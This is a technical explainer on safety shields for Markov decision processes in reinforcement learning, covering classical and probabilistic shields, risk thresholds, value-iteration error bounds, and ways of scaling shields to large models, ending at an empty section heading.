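# Safety shields for Markov decision processes under model uncertainty

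## What is a safety shield, and what problem does it solve?

A safety shield is a mechanism that stops a decision-making agent from taking actions that carry too much risk. Before an action takes effect, the shield uses a model of the environment to check the action's possible consequences against a safety requirement, and it blocks or replaces the action if it puts that requirement at risk. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed the idea for hardware designs too complex to verify, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reinforcement learning.

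In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many runs it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. To find out which actions lead to high reward, it has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and some of these cause accidents. A negative reward can penalise each accident, but the agent learns from the penalty only by having the accident, and nothing guarantees that accidents stop once the agent has learned its task.

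Experiments mostly support this. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart for every crash into a wall. The car's reward rose during training, but it was still crashing at the end, while a shielded car learned faster and never crashed. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) had an agent cross slippery ground beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training; with a shield, it rarely fell in. Penalties do sometimes work eventually. In a drone simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), the unshielded agent learned to avoid a second, hostile drone, but only after a series of collisions. These experiments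 all use small simulated worlds, and they illustrate the problem without measuring how often a real system would fail.

### Markov decision processes and the shortcut example

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set S of states, a start state s0, a set A of actions and, for each state s and each action a available there, the probabilities P(s,a,s′) of moving to each next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of policy that maps the history of the run so far to a probability distribution over the available actions, so the choice of action can depend on the past and can be random.

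Some states are unsafe: a collision, a fall, an empty battery in mid-air. The safety requirement limits the probability that a run ever reaches one of them. With U for the set of unsafe states and p for the total risk limit, a policy π is safe if

Pr_π(a run from s0 ever reaches U) ≤ p.

Requirements about the order or timing of events can also be expressed as avoiding unsafe states. For a rule such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds", the modeller adds a small automaton to the state. The automaton records the relevant part of the past and enters an unsafe state when a run breaks the rule.

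Two quantities recur in everything that follows. The minimal risk V_min(s) is the lowest probability of ever reaching U from s that any policy can achieve; it equals 1 in the unsafe states themselves. The action risk Q_min(s,a) is the probability of reaching U if the agent takes action a in s and acts as safely as possible from then on:

Q_min(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s,a,s′) · V_min(s′).

In every state outside U, V_min(s) is the smallest action risk available there.

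A small example, adapted from Heck and colleagues, shows how these quantities behave. An agent must pass through three states, s0, s1 and s2, to reach its goal. In s0 it chooses between a shortcut, which ends in a crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to s1, and a detour, which always leads safely to s1. In s1 it faces the same choice on the way to s2. In s2 the only action crashes with probability 0.1. The total risk limit is p = 0.2.

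| Choice in s0 | Choice in s1 | Probability of a crash | Within the limit of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| detour | detour | 0.1 | yes |
| shortcut | detour | 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 | yes |
| detour | shortcut | 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 | yes |
| shortcut | shortcut | 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271 | no |

The minimal risk is 0.1 in all three states, since the agent can always take the detours but can never avoid the last step. The risk of the shortcut is 0.19 in both s0 and s1. Randomized policies can mix the rows of the table. For example, a policy that chooses at the start, with equal probability, to take both shortcuts or both detours crashes with probability (0.271 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1855. This is within the limit, although the policy attempts both shortcuts in half of its runs.

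### Changing the objective or blocking the action

The example also shows why penalties give only coarse control over behaviour. Suppose each attempted shortcut earns b points and a crash loses c points. Compared with two detours, one shortcut changes the expected reward by b − 0.09c. Two shortcuts change it by 1.9b − 0.171c, exactly 1.9 times as much, because the agent reaches the second only if it survives the first. So if c is below about 11 times b, the agent does best to take both shortcuts, and if c is above that, it does best to take neither. No penalty makes a single shortcut, which is both safe and faster than two detours, the unique best choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem: an agent may accept a penalty of −100 for a collision if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if it misjudges the value of a state it has rarely seen. Raising the penalty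 can also lower the reward an agent achieves. In a grid world with bombs, the unshielded agent that Alshiekh and colleagues trained with large penalties never reached the reward level of its less heavily penalised counterpart.

Constrained optimisation solves part of this problem. In a constrained MDP, cost is separate from reward, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget d. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs nothing, the expected cost is the crash probability, and d = 0.2 expresses the limit of the example exactly. However, the agent may still violate the constraint before training has found such a policy. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes safe exploration, where the constraint holds throughout training, from safe convergence, where it holds only for the final policy.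 Many methods aim for safe convergence or for a bound on the total violation. For instance, the guarantees in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) limit the violation that accumulates over learning but do not imply safety in each episode. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports that many methods commit serious violations during training, especially when the agent explores new states or actions. Most of them apply a penalty only after a violation has occurred, according to *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

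Putting the constraint back into the objective as a penalty still requires choosing a coefficient. The penalty is then ρ·φ(J_c − d), where J_c is the expected cost, d the budget, ρ the coefficient and φ a function that is zero as long as the policy stays within budget. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth φ typically reproduces the constrained problem exactly only as ρ tends to infinity, and that large coefficients can make training noisy and the policy overcautious. The algorithm in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* kept to its constraints during training, but this was an observed result, not a proven guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lagrangian methods, which turn the constraint into an adjustable penalty, cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time.

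A shield intervenes on individual actions without changing the objective, both throughout training and afterwards. But it needs a model of the danger in advance, which many constrained methods don't require.

### The classical shield

Bloem and colleagues illustrated shields with a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may process signals from car sensors, pedestrian buttons and neighbouring lights, which makes it too complex to verify. A shield attached to its output enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a phase before green passes from one road to the other. If the controller outputs green for both roads, the shield turns at least one of them red in the same time step. Bloem and colleagues required shields to have two properties. Correctness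 means that the controller and the shield together always satisfy the rules. Minimum interference means that the shield changes an output only when it must, and as little as possible, so it cannot simply show red to everyone forever.

Alshiekh and colleagues replaced the controller with a learning agent and attached the shield in two ways. A pre-shield acts before the agent decides. It maps the current state s to a set σ_pre(s) of allowed actions, from which the agent picks one. A post-shield acts after the agent proposes an action a in state s. It outputs the action σ_post(s,a) that the environment will execute, which is a itself if a is acceptable and a replacement otherwise. Each kind can be converted into the other. The actions that a post-shield leaves unchanged form the allowed set of a pre-shield, and a pre-shield becomes a post-shield when every action outside its allowed set is given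 a replacement. Some shields also use the history of the run, but the classical shield needs only the current state of its model.

A backward search computes the classical shield, which treats safety as all or nothing. The search first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a dangerous state, whatever the probability, and repeats this until it finds no new states. This takes time linear in the size of the model. The unmarked states form the winning region W, a name from game theory, where the environment is treated as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. In terms of risk, W contains exactly the states with V_min(s) = 0. In each state of W, the shield allows the actions whose possible next states all lie in W and blocks the rest.

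The search has to look ahead because an accident can become unavoidable long before it happens. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the inflow valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. After each change, the valve has to keep its position for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, an inflow of 2 litres per second with no outflow could bring the level to 100 by the time the valve can close again. When the level runs low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. The search covered a game of 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

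This rule applies to one action at a time, but it guarantees safety for the whole run. If a run starts in W, every allowed action leads to a state in W, so by induction the run never leaves W. The run is therefore safe, because W contains no unsafe states. The agent also cannot get stuck, because every state in W has at least one action that keeps the run in W.

The rule also does not change any policy whose risk is exactly zero. Suppose the shield blocks an action a that such a policy might choose in a state s it can reach. Then a leads with positive probability to a state s′ outside W, where V_min(s′) > 0. From s′, the policy reaches an unsafe state with probability at least V_min(s′). The probability of reaching s, choosing a, moving to s′ and then failing is a product of positive numbers, which contradicts the assumption that the policy has zero risk. Heck and colleagues state both guarantees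 as a single theorem for the limit p = 0, which says that the shield makes every policy safe and does not change any policy that was already safe. The shield does not need a record of earlier steps, because the total risk of any number of zero-risk steps is zero.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove a slightly weaker form of the second guarantee, because their shield works from an abstraction, a coarse description of what the environment might do. For every action the shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action has a positive probability of leading to a violation. The real environment may be more benign, so a coarse abstraction can make the shield block some harmless actions. The agent still stays safe as long as the abstraction includes everything that can really happen.

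### When zero risk is out of reach

In the shortcut example, the classical shield cannot allow any action. The backward search marks the crash, then s2, whose only action can crash, then s1, where both actions can lead to s2, and finally s0. This leaves no state in the winning region where the agent still has to make a decision. In practice, one adds a fallback for such cases. The shield of Pranger and Könighofer then permits only the least risky actions, which here are the two detours. This keeps the crash probability at 0.1, but it also forbids the policies with a single shortcut, even though their risk of 0.19 is within the limit of 0.2.

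Real systems often resemble s2. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but can cause catastrophes when they do. A model that omits these failures is too optimistic, while one that allows them at any moment leaves no useful action. Similarly, a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with aircraft that fly erratically.

Even where a shield can eliminate risk, doing so can restrict the agent's choices or lower its reward. Heck and colleagues tested the classical shield on a small grid of slippery cells with a pit, which some policies avoid with certainty. An agent trained only for reward fell into the pit with probability 0.125. The shield reduced this to zero but accepted only 2 per cent of the agent's choices. Without a shield, the agent would already have met a risk limit of 0.2. How much a shield restricts an agent depends heavily on how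 the agent was trained. In a larger drone-delivery model, the same kind of shield accepted 16 per cent of a reward-seeking agent's choices and almost 99 per cent of those of an agent trained to be careful. Könighofer and colleagues tested shields in a task where wind could push a drone against a building. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take the longest route around the buildings, and the drone earned less reward than under shields that allowed a risk of 3 or 5 per cent.

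For these reasons, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) proposed shields that allow violations with a small probability in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Their δ-shield compares each action with the safest one available. A shield of this kind has to compute how likely an action is to lead to an unsafe state, not just whether it can.

### What the model has to contain

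A shield needs a model of only those parts of the system that affect safety. Jansen and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that earns rewards for picking up passengers and must keep its probability of a collision below 0.5 per cent. Which passengers are still waiting affects the reward but not the collisions, so the safety-relevant model can omit both this information and the rewards. The model includes the positions and movements of the taxi and other traffic, and a label for the states that count as collisions. While the taxi drives, the shield also needs a way to translate sensor readings into states of the model, because it must identify the current state to look up its risk.

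How detailed a model a shield needs depends on the kind of shield. A classical shield needs only a list of the possible transitions, so it is useful when there are too few data to estimate their probabilities. A probabilistic shield also needs the probabilities, which introduces a second kind of uncertainty. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance. If a shortcut has a known crash probability of 0.1, whether a particular trip ends in a crash is chance, while not knowing whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.12 is ignorance. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that more data reduce ignorance but not chance. An ordinary MDP represents chance well but cannot represent ignorance, because it assigns a single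 probability to each transition no matter how little evidence supports it.

A small error in these numbers can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose that the shortcut really crashes with probability 0.12, while the model has 0.1 and is otherwise correct. A policy with one shortcut then has a risk of 1 − 0.88 · 0.9 = 0.208. This exceeds the limit, even though the shield correctly computed 0.19 from its model. Most shields assume that the safety-relevant probabilities are known, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that this is seldom the case in practice. Their shields use robust MDPs, which replace each probability with a set of possible ones.

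## How does a shield decide which actions are too risky?

Suppose for now that the probabilities in the model are exact. A probabilistic shield then has to calculate the risk of each action and compare it with a threshold. Calculating the risk is a standard problem, although the most common algorithm slightly underestimates it. The comparison causes more trouble, because a series of actions whose risks are each below the threshold can add up to an unacceptable risk.

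### Calculating the minimal risk

The minimal risk satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V_min(s) = 1 if s is in U,

V_min(s) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s,a,s′) · V_min(s′) otherwise.

The sum in the second line is the action risk Q_min(s,a).

In the shortcut example, one can solve the equation backwards from the last step, which gives V_min(s2) = 0.1. In s1, the detour then has risk 0.1 and the shortcut has risk 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, so V_min(s1) = 0.1. The same calculation gives V_min(s0) = 0.1.

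This works because no run in the example returns to an earlier state. In a model with loops, the value of a state can depend on itself, and the equation can have several solutions. Suppose a robot can wait in a parking bay indefinitely, while driving out has a risk of 0.3. The equation for the bay is V = min(V, 0.3), which every number from 0 to 0.3 satisfies. The true minimal risk is 0, since the robot can stay there. In general, V_min is the smallest solution, as Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) explain in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

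### Turning a rule into a set of unsafe states

For rules about the order or timing of events, the set U comes from an automaton that the modeller adds to the state. Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Its most common form, linear temporal logic, has the operators G for "always" and X for "at the next step". With steps of one second, the rule that an opened valve stays open for three seconds becomes

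G((¬open ∧ X open) → (X X open ∧ X X X open)).

In words: whenever the valve is closed now and open one second later, it is also open in the two seconds after that.

A standard translation turns this formula into an automaton that follows the run step by step and recognises violations. If the valve starts closed, five automaton states are enough:

| Current automaton state | Next state if the valve is open | Next state if the valve is closed |
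|---|---|---|
| closed | open 1 | closed |
| open 1 | open 2 | violated |
| open 2 | open 3 | violated |
| open 3 | open 3 | closed |
| violated | violated | violated |

Combining the automaton with the MDP gives a product whose states are pairs (s,q) of an MDP state s and an automaton state q. When the agent takes action a in (s,q), the MDP moves to s′ with probability P(s,a,s′), and the automaton moves from q to the state that the table gives for the valve position in s′. The automaton never has more than one possible move, so the product has the same choices and probabilities as the original MDP. U is the set of all pairs in which q is "violated". The probability that a policy breaks the rule in the original MDP equals the probability that it reaches U in the product.

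The product lets a shield treat the same physical situation differently depending on what happened before. If the tank is half full and the valve is open, closing it is harmless in "open 3" but breaks the rule in "open 1". The disadvantage is that the product can have a state for every pair of MDP and automaton states. The valve rule can multiply the number of states by five, and a 30-minute deadline counted in seconds needs a counter with about 1,800 values.

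This construction works for safety properties, which are rules whose violation can be detected after finitely many steps. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not such a rule, because the drone might still arrive no matter how long it has been in the air. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) includes destinations by requiring the agent to reach a target state before any unsafe one, so the risk it limits also covers runs that never arrive.

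### Linear programming and value iteration

There are two main ways to solve the Bellman equation when the model has loops. The first is linear programming, which optimises a linear expression under linear constraints. The program has a variable x(s) for each state. It sets x(s) = 1 in the unsafe states and x(s) = 0 in the winning region, which the backward search for the classical shield finds. For every other state s and each action a available there, it requires

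x(s) ≤ Σ_s′ P(s,a,s′) · x(s′),

and it makes the sum of all x(s) as large as possible. In the shortcut example, the last step gives x(s2) ≤ 0.1 and the detours give x(s0) ≤ x(s1) ≤ x(s2), so all three variables end up at 0.1. Linear programming takes polynomial time in theory, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call it inefficient in practice, and state-of-the-art methods use value iteration instead.

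Value iteration starts with the value 1 in the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. Each round computes new values by inserting the current ones into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. In the shortcut example, s2 reaches its correct value of 0.1 in the first round, s1 in the second and s0 in the third. After k rounds, the value of a state is the lowest probability of reaching U within k steps. Shields with a finite lookahead also use this probability to measure risk.

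Allowing more steps can only raise this probability, so the values approach V_min from below. In models with loops, they usually never reach it. Model checkers therefore stop when the values change by less than some tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in most tools. As Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, this tolerance generally has no formal relation to the remaining error.

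An example adapted from theirs shows how large the error can be. A robot is stuck on a railway track. In each step, a train hits it with probability 0.1, it gets free with probability 0.1, and it stays stuck with probability 0.8. Being hit and getting free are equally likely, so the true risk is 0.5. Value iteration multiplies the old value by 0.8 and adds 0.1 in each round, which gives 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on. With a tolerance of 0.05, it stops after five rounds at about 0.336. The last change was 0.041, and the remaining error is 0.164, four times as much. If the robot stayed stuck with probability 0.998 and the other two outcomes had probability 0.001 each, the error would be 499 times the last change.

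An error in this direction is dangerous for a shield. A shield that accepts risks of up to 0.4 would let the robot drive onto the track because the estimated risk is 0.336. An estimate that is too high can only make a shield with a fixed threshold overcautious. According to Hartmanns and Kaminski, value iteration converges fast enough in most case studies to keep the error within the tolerance. However, researchers have found larger errors in benchmarks and real-life case studies as well as in specially constructed examples.

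### Getting an upper bound

Interval iteration runs a second value iteration from above, starting with 1. For the stuck robot, the first upper values are 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756. After five rounds the true risk must lie between 0.336 and 0.664, and after 21 rounds the gap is less than 0.01. The bounds are valid whenever the computation stops, which makes this an anytime algorithm, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes. The upper bound can stay too high in loops where the agent can remain forever. In the parking bay, it falls to 0.3 and stays there, although the true value is 0. To prevent this, the algorithm first uses the backward search to find all states with a minimal risk of 0 and fixes their values at 0. Interval iteration normally reports the midpoint between its bounds, but a shield should use the upper bound because the midpoint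 can be lower than the true risk.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) derives upper bounds on the risk from the probability that a run has reached the unsafe states within k steps and the probability that its outcome is still open. For the stuck robot, these are 0.1 and 0.8 after one step. The total risk r therefore satisfies r ≤ 0.1 + 0.8r, which gives r ≤ 0.5, and in this case the bound is exact. With several states, the highest risk among the undecided states replaces the r on the right-hand side. Choices between actions complicate the method, because the bound for k steps cannot always build on the results for k − 1.

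Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound and then checks it. It runs ordinary value iteration, adds a small amount to the result to form the guess, and applies one more round to that guess. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. For the stuck robot, a guess of 0.47 rises to 0.476 and fails the check, while a guess of 0.524 falls to about 0.519 and passes. The check works because raising the inputs to a round of value iteration never lowers its outputs. Ordinary value iteration starts below the guess, and a further round does not raise the guess, so the values never exceed it, and neither does their limit, V_min. If the check fails, the algorithm improves the lower bound with a smaller tolerance and guesses again. Hartmanns and Kaminski designed the algorithm for the common case in which value iteration is already close to the answer and only lacks a proof.

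None of the three methods is clearly the fastest overall, according to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. Another option is to compute with exact fractions, which the model checker Storm supports, but the amount of computation required restricts this to smaller models.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

Once the risks are known, the shield needs a rule for comparing them. The δ-shield, which Jansen and colleagues first posted in 2018 and published in 2020 in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, allows action a in state s if

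δ · Q_min(s,a) ≤ V_min(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing, so a higher δ makes the shield stricter. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because in some states every action is dangerous, and an absolute threshold could then block them all.

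The shield provably leaves the minimal risk of every state unchanged. The safest action in a state has risk V_min(s), and δ · V_min(s) cannot exceed V_min(s), so this action always passes. An agent that always takes the safest action can therefore behave exactly as it would without a shield. This also means that the agent never runs out of actions, and that the shield can be computed for each state separately, since blocking actions elsewhere does not change the risks. The theorem does not limit the risk of an agent that chooses actions other than the safest ones.

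If the risks are only known approximately, the shield must use an upper bound on Q_min(s,a) and a lower bound on V_min(s) to be sure that an action meets the condition.

An additive δ-shield, which Heck and colleagues use in their experiments, is based on the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. It allows action a in state s if Q_min(s,a) − V_min(s) ≤ δ. Here δ = 0 is the strictest setting, and higher values make the shield more permissive.

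The third rule compares every action with the same absolute threshold θ and allows a if Q_min(s,a) ≤ θ. Some states may have no such action. Galesloot and colleagues first assume there are no such states, because otherwise no shield meets the requirement. But in practice, an agent can reach one by bad luck. For example, suppose an action leads to a completely safe state with probability 0.8 and to a state with a minimal risk of 0.5 with probability 0.2. Its risk is therefore 0.1, so a shield with θ = 0.2 allows it. If the agent ends up in the second state, every action there exceeds the threshold.

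The usual solution is a fallback with a margin κ. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two cases in one definition:

- If V_min(s) ≤ θ, the shield allows every action with Q_min(s,a) ≤ θ.
- Otherwise, it allows every action with Q_min(s,a) ≤ V_min(s) + κ.

Galesloot and colleagues used θ = 0.2 in three small benchmarks and θ = 0.01 in a larger maze with moving ghosts. They set κ between 0.01 and 0.05. The fallback makes the shield slightly inconsistent. With θ = 0.2 and κ = 0.05, the shield permits only the safest actions in a state with a minimal risk of 0.2, but it permits actions with a risk of up to 0.26 in a state with a minimal risk of 0.21.

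The three rules can disagree sharply. The following table shows what each does with an action that is riskier than the safest one available.

| Minimal risk V_min(s) | Risk of the action Q_min(s,a) | Multiplicative, δ = 0.5 | Additive, δ = 0.05 | Absolute, θ = 0.2 and κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | allowed | blocked | blocked |

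The multiplicative rule becomes more lenient as the danger to the agent increases. Once V_min(s) reaches δ, the rule allows every action, even one that is certain to lead to disaster.

### How acceptable risks add up

All three rules are threshold shields, which allow or block each action based only on its risk from the current state onward. The shortcut example shows why this doesn't limit total risk. Each shortcut has a risk of 0.19, so an absolute threshold of 0.2 allows both. The δ-shield also allows both for any δ up to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. But an agent that takes both shortcuts crashes with probability 0.271, above the 0.2 limit on total risk.

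The figure of 0.19 for the first shortcut is calculated correctly, on the assumption that the agent will take the detour in s1. When the agent arrives in s1, the shield calculates the risk afresh from there, assuming only that the agent will act safely after its next action. This assumption can therefore lead the shield to allow a risky action at every step, even if the agent never acts as safely as assumed.

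The total risk approaches 1 as the number of shortcuts in a row grows. An agent that takes n shortcuts before the last step crashes with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, which is about 0.69 for ten shortcuts and 0.89 for twenty, although the risk of each shortcut is still 0.19 when the shield checks it.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the risks in s0 and s1 are identical, so any threshold that blocks one shortcut also blocks the other. If θ is below 0.19, or δ above 0.526, the shield blocks both shortcuts, even for agents that would have taken only one and stayed within the limit.

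Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may violate the requirement with high probability, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues criticise the shield for this. Jansen and colleagues also describe a more conservative rule, which rates each action by assuming that the agent will behave as dangerously as possible afterwards. In the shortcut example, this gives the first shortcut a risk of 0.271 and the first detour a risk of 0.19. With a limit of 0.2, the shield would block the first shortcut and allow the second, and the total risk could not exceed 0.19. But with a limit of 0.15, it would block both actions in s0 and leave the agent stuck, even though taking both detours has a risk of only 0.1. They did not adopt the rule for this reason and because it may restrict the agent too much.

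A model checker can also test a threshold shield after it is built. The shielded MDP leaves out the blocked actions, so the model checker can compute the highest risk that any policy can reach in it. If this risk is within the total risk limit, the shield is safe for every agent. In the shortcut example with θ = 0.2, the check would return 0.271, which is over the limit.

The multiplicative rule can also be much too strict. Suppose the last step of the example is completely safe. The minimal risk is then 0 in all three states, each shortcut has a risk of 0.1, and taking both has a total risk of 0.19, which is within the limit. The δ-shield still blocks both shortcuts, because δ · 0.1 ≤ 0 is false for every positive δ. Setting δ = 0 makes the condition true, but then the shield allows everything. Whenever the minimal risk at the start is 0, the designer can choose only between the classical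 shield and no shield. The minimal risk at the start was 0 in all four models that Heck and colleagues tested, and the multiplicative δ-shield behaved like the classical one there. The additive and absolute rules do not have this problem.

### The case for threshold shields

Threshold shields are still used despite these weaknesses. Könighofer and colleagues defend them in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* with a thought experiment. At each step, an agent can choose between a safe action A and a risky action B, and its probability of reaching an unsafe state within four steps must be at most 0.1. A policy meets this requirement if it takes B at most once. If the agent has taken B once without reaching an unsafe state, should the shield let it take B again?

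They consider three kinds of shield. The first always forbids B, which is safe here, but in other models the same strictness could block every action even though safe policies exist. The second records the first B and forbids another. This would meet the requirement, but they object that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived. They prefer the third, which allows B whenever the agent can still meet the requirement from its current position. They acknowledge that the agent may then take B in every step and violate the requirement.

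Whether a shield should count risks the agent has already survived depends on what the limit is for. If the limit sets how much danger is acceptable at any given moment, those risks no longer matter. If it sets how many runs out of a thousand may end in an accident, every risk counts, because the earlier risks will have caused accidents in some of those runs.

Threshold shields are also simple to run because they need only the current state of the model and a table of risks. In experiments by Heck and colleagues on models with 15 to about 87,000 states, computing V_min took less than a second. The δ-shields then answered 2,200 to 3,000 queries per second, including the time to simulate the environment, and added less than 14 megabytes of memory. Shields that kept a running total of past risk answered 1,500 to 2,600 queries per second in the same experiments, so tracking past risk does not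 have to be slow.

Finally, one can adjust a threshold shield while the agent is running. The table contains the risks themselves, so a new δ takes effect without new model checking. Jansen and colleagues use this for what they call iterative weakening. If the agent stops making progress on its task, the shield lowers δ a little to allow more actions, then restores the old value once the agent is making progress again. Könighofer and colleagues suggest tightening the threshold when an agent learns behaviour that brings it close to unsafe states.

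## How are shields built for models too large to analyse whole?

The shields described so far read the risk of each action from a table, so someone has to compute the risks for every state in advance. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the time this takes grows only linearly with the number of states, actions and steps of lookahead. But the number of states grows exponentially as the environment becomes more complex.

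A state has to include everything that affects what can happen next, and each additional item multiplies the number of states. A robot alone in a warehouse with 100 possible positions has 100 states. With one forklift there are 100², or 10,000, and with four forklifts there are 100⁵, or 10 billion. If the model also records whether a package is waiting on each of 50 shelves, the number grows by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Current shielding methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

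### Shrinking the computation

Jansen and colleagues faced this problem in the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the agent collects dots in a maze and has to avoid ghosts. They combined six remedies. One of them, described below, treats each ghost separately.

Leaving out the rewards, such as the waiting passengers in the taxi example, shrinks the model the most. In the full model, each dot is either still in the maze or gone, so every dot doubles the number of states. Without the dots, the model of the classic maze has about 10¹² states instead of 10⁵⁰. Leaving them out doesn't affect the shield as long as they are irrelevant to safety. If the ghosts became faster as the dots ran out, a model without dots would contain the wrong probabilities.

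The smaller model still needs probabilities for the ghosts' moves. Jansen and colleagues watched ghosts in small mazes and counted how often they moved in each direction. To reduce the data needed, they grouped the agent's positions into zones relative to the ghost, such as near or far and north or south. They estimated the probability of a move as its share of all observed moves by a ghost in the same place with the agent in the same zone. They could reuse this behaviour model in larger mazes, but it assumes that a ghost reacts to the agent's zone rather than its exact position.

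Even 10¹² states are too many to analyse at once, so Jansen and colleagues computed the risk over a finite lookahead of h = 10 steps. This makes most of the maze irrelevant to any single decision. It also helps when some risk is unavoidable. If every step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.001, the probability of an accident over an unlimited time is 1 whatever the agent does, so the shield has no basis for preferring one action to another. Over ten steps the unavoidable risk is only about 0.01, and actions can be compared by their risk. A short lookahead also leaves less time for errors in the estimated probabilities to accumulate. However, the shield does not account for any danger more than h steps away.

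With a finite lookahead, the risk in a state depends only on the states that the agent can reach within h steps. Jansen and colleagues therefore built a separate small model for each state in which the agent has to decide. The results can be combined because the δ-shield can treat each state on its own, as the previous section explained. Using separate models saves memory and lets several processors share the work. However, neighbouring states share much of their future, so the method recomputes many of the same values. The largest maze required 269,426 runs of the model checker, on models with up to roughly a million states.

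Each small model can also leave out ghosts that are too far away to matter. If the agent and a ghost both move one cell per step, they cannot meet within ten steps when they start more than 20 moves apart. Leaving out such a ghost does not change the computed risk, so it adds no error beyond that of the finite lookahead.

Finally, the shield can cover only the most dangerous states. In a warehouse, for example, these may be the crossings near the exit, where all the forklifts have to pass. Covering fewer states reduces the number of models in proportion to the number of states left out. But the designer has to know in advance where accidents are likely, and the agent has no protection anywhere else.

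### Treating obstacles one at a time

The number of states grows fastest with the number of moving obstacles, so it is tempting to analyse each obstacle in a model of its own. In the warehouse with four forklifts, this replaces one model of 10 billion states with four models of 10,000 states each. Jansen and colleagues combine the separate results with the inclusion-exclusion principle. If an action has risk r₁ with respect to the first obstacle and r₂ with respect to the second, its total risk is

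r₁ + r₂ − r₁ · r₂.

They justify this by arguing that a collision with one obstacle is statistically independent of a collision with another.

Even with independence, the formula has a weakness because each of the two risks is a minimum, calculated as if the agent does whatever is safest with respect to that one obstacle. Doing so may be dangerous with respect to the other obstacle. Suppose an action takes the agent into a corridor that it has to leave by the left or the right exit. Forklift 1 hits it with probability 0.5 if it leaves by the left, and forklift 2 hits it with the same probability if it leaves by the right.

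| | Risk from forklift 1 | Risk from forklift 2 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave by the left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| leave by the right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| lowest value in each column | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The separate analyses give r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 0, and the formula combines them into a total risk of 0, but the agent cannot leave the corridor with a risk below 0.5. A shield that relies on the formula would let the agent walk into this trap.

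The independence assumption is also doubtful. Ghosts that react to the agent's position do not move independently of each other, and an agent that dodges one ghost may run into another. If the first collision ends the run, two collisions can never happen in the same run, so the probability of either is r₁ + r₂, which is more than the formula gives.

A more cautious method is for the designer to pick a fixed escape route, compute the risk from each obstacle along it, and add the results. The sum is never lower than the probability of hitting at least one obstacle on that route, whether or not the collisions are independent. Since the agent can follow the route, the sum is an upper bound on the minimal risk. In the corridor the sum is 0.5 for either exit, which is correct, but in other cases it will be too high because an agent on a fixed route does not react to what the obstacles do.

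### The PAC-MAN and warehouse experiments

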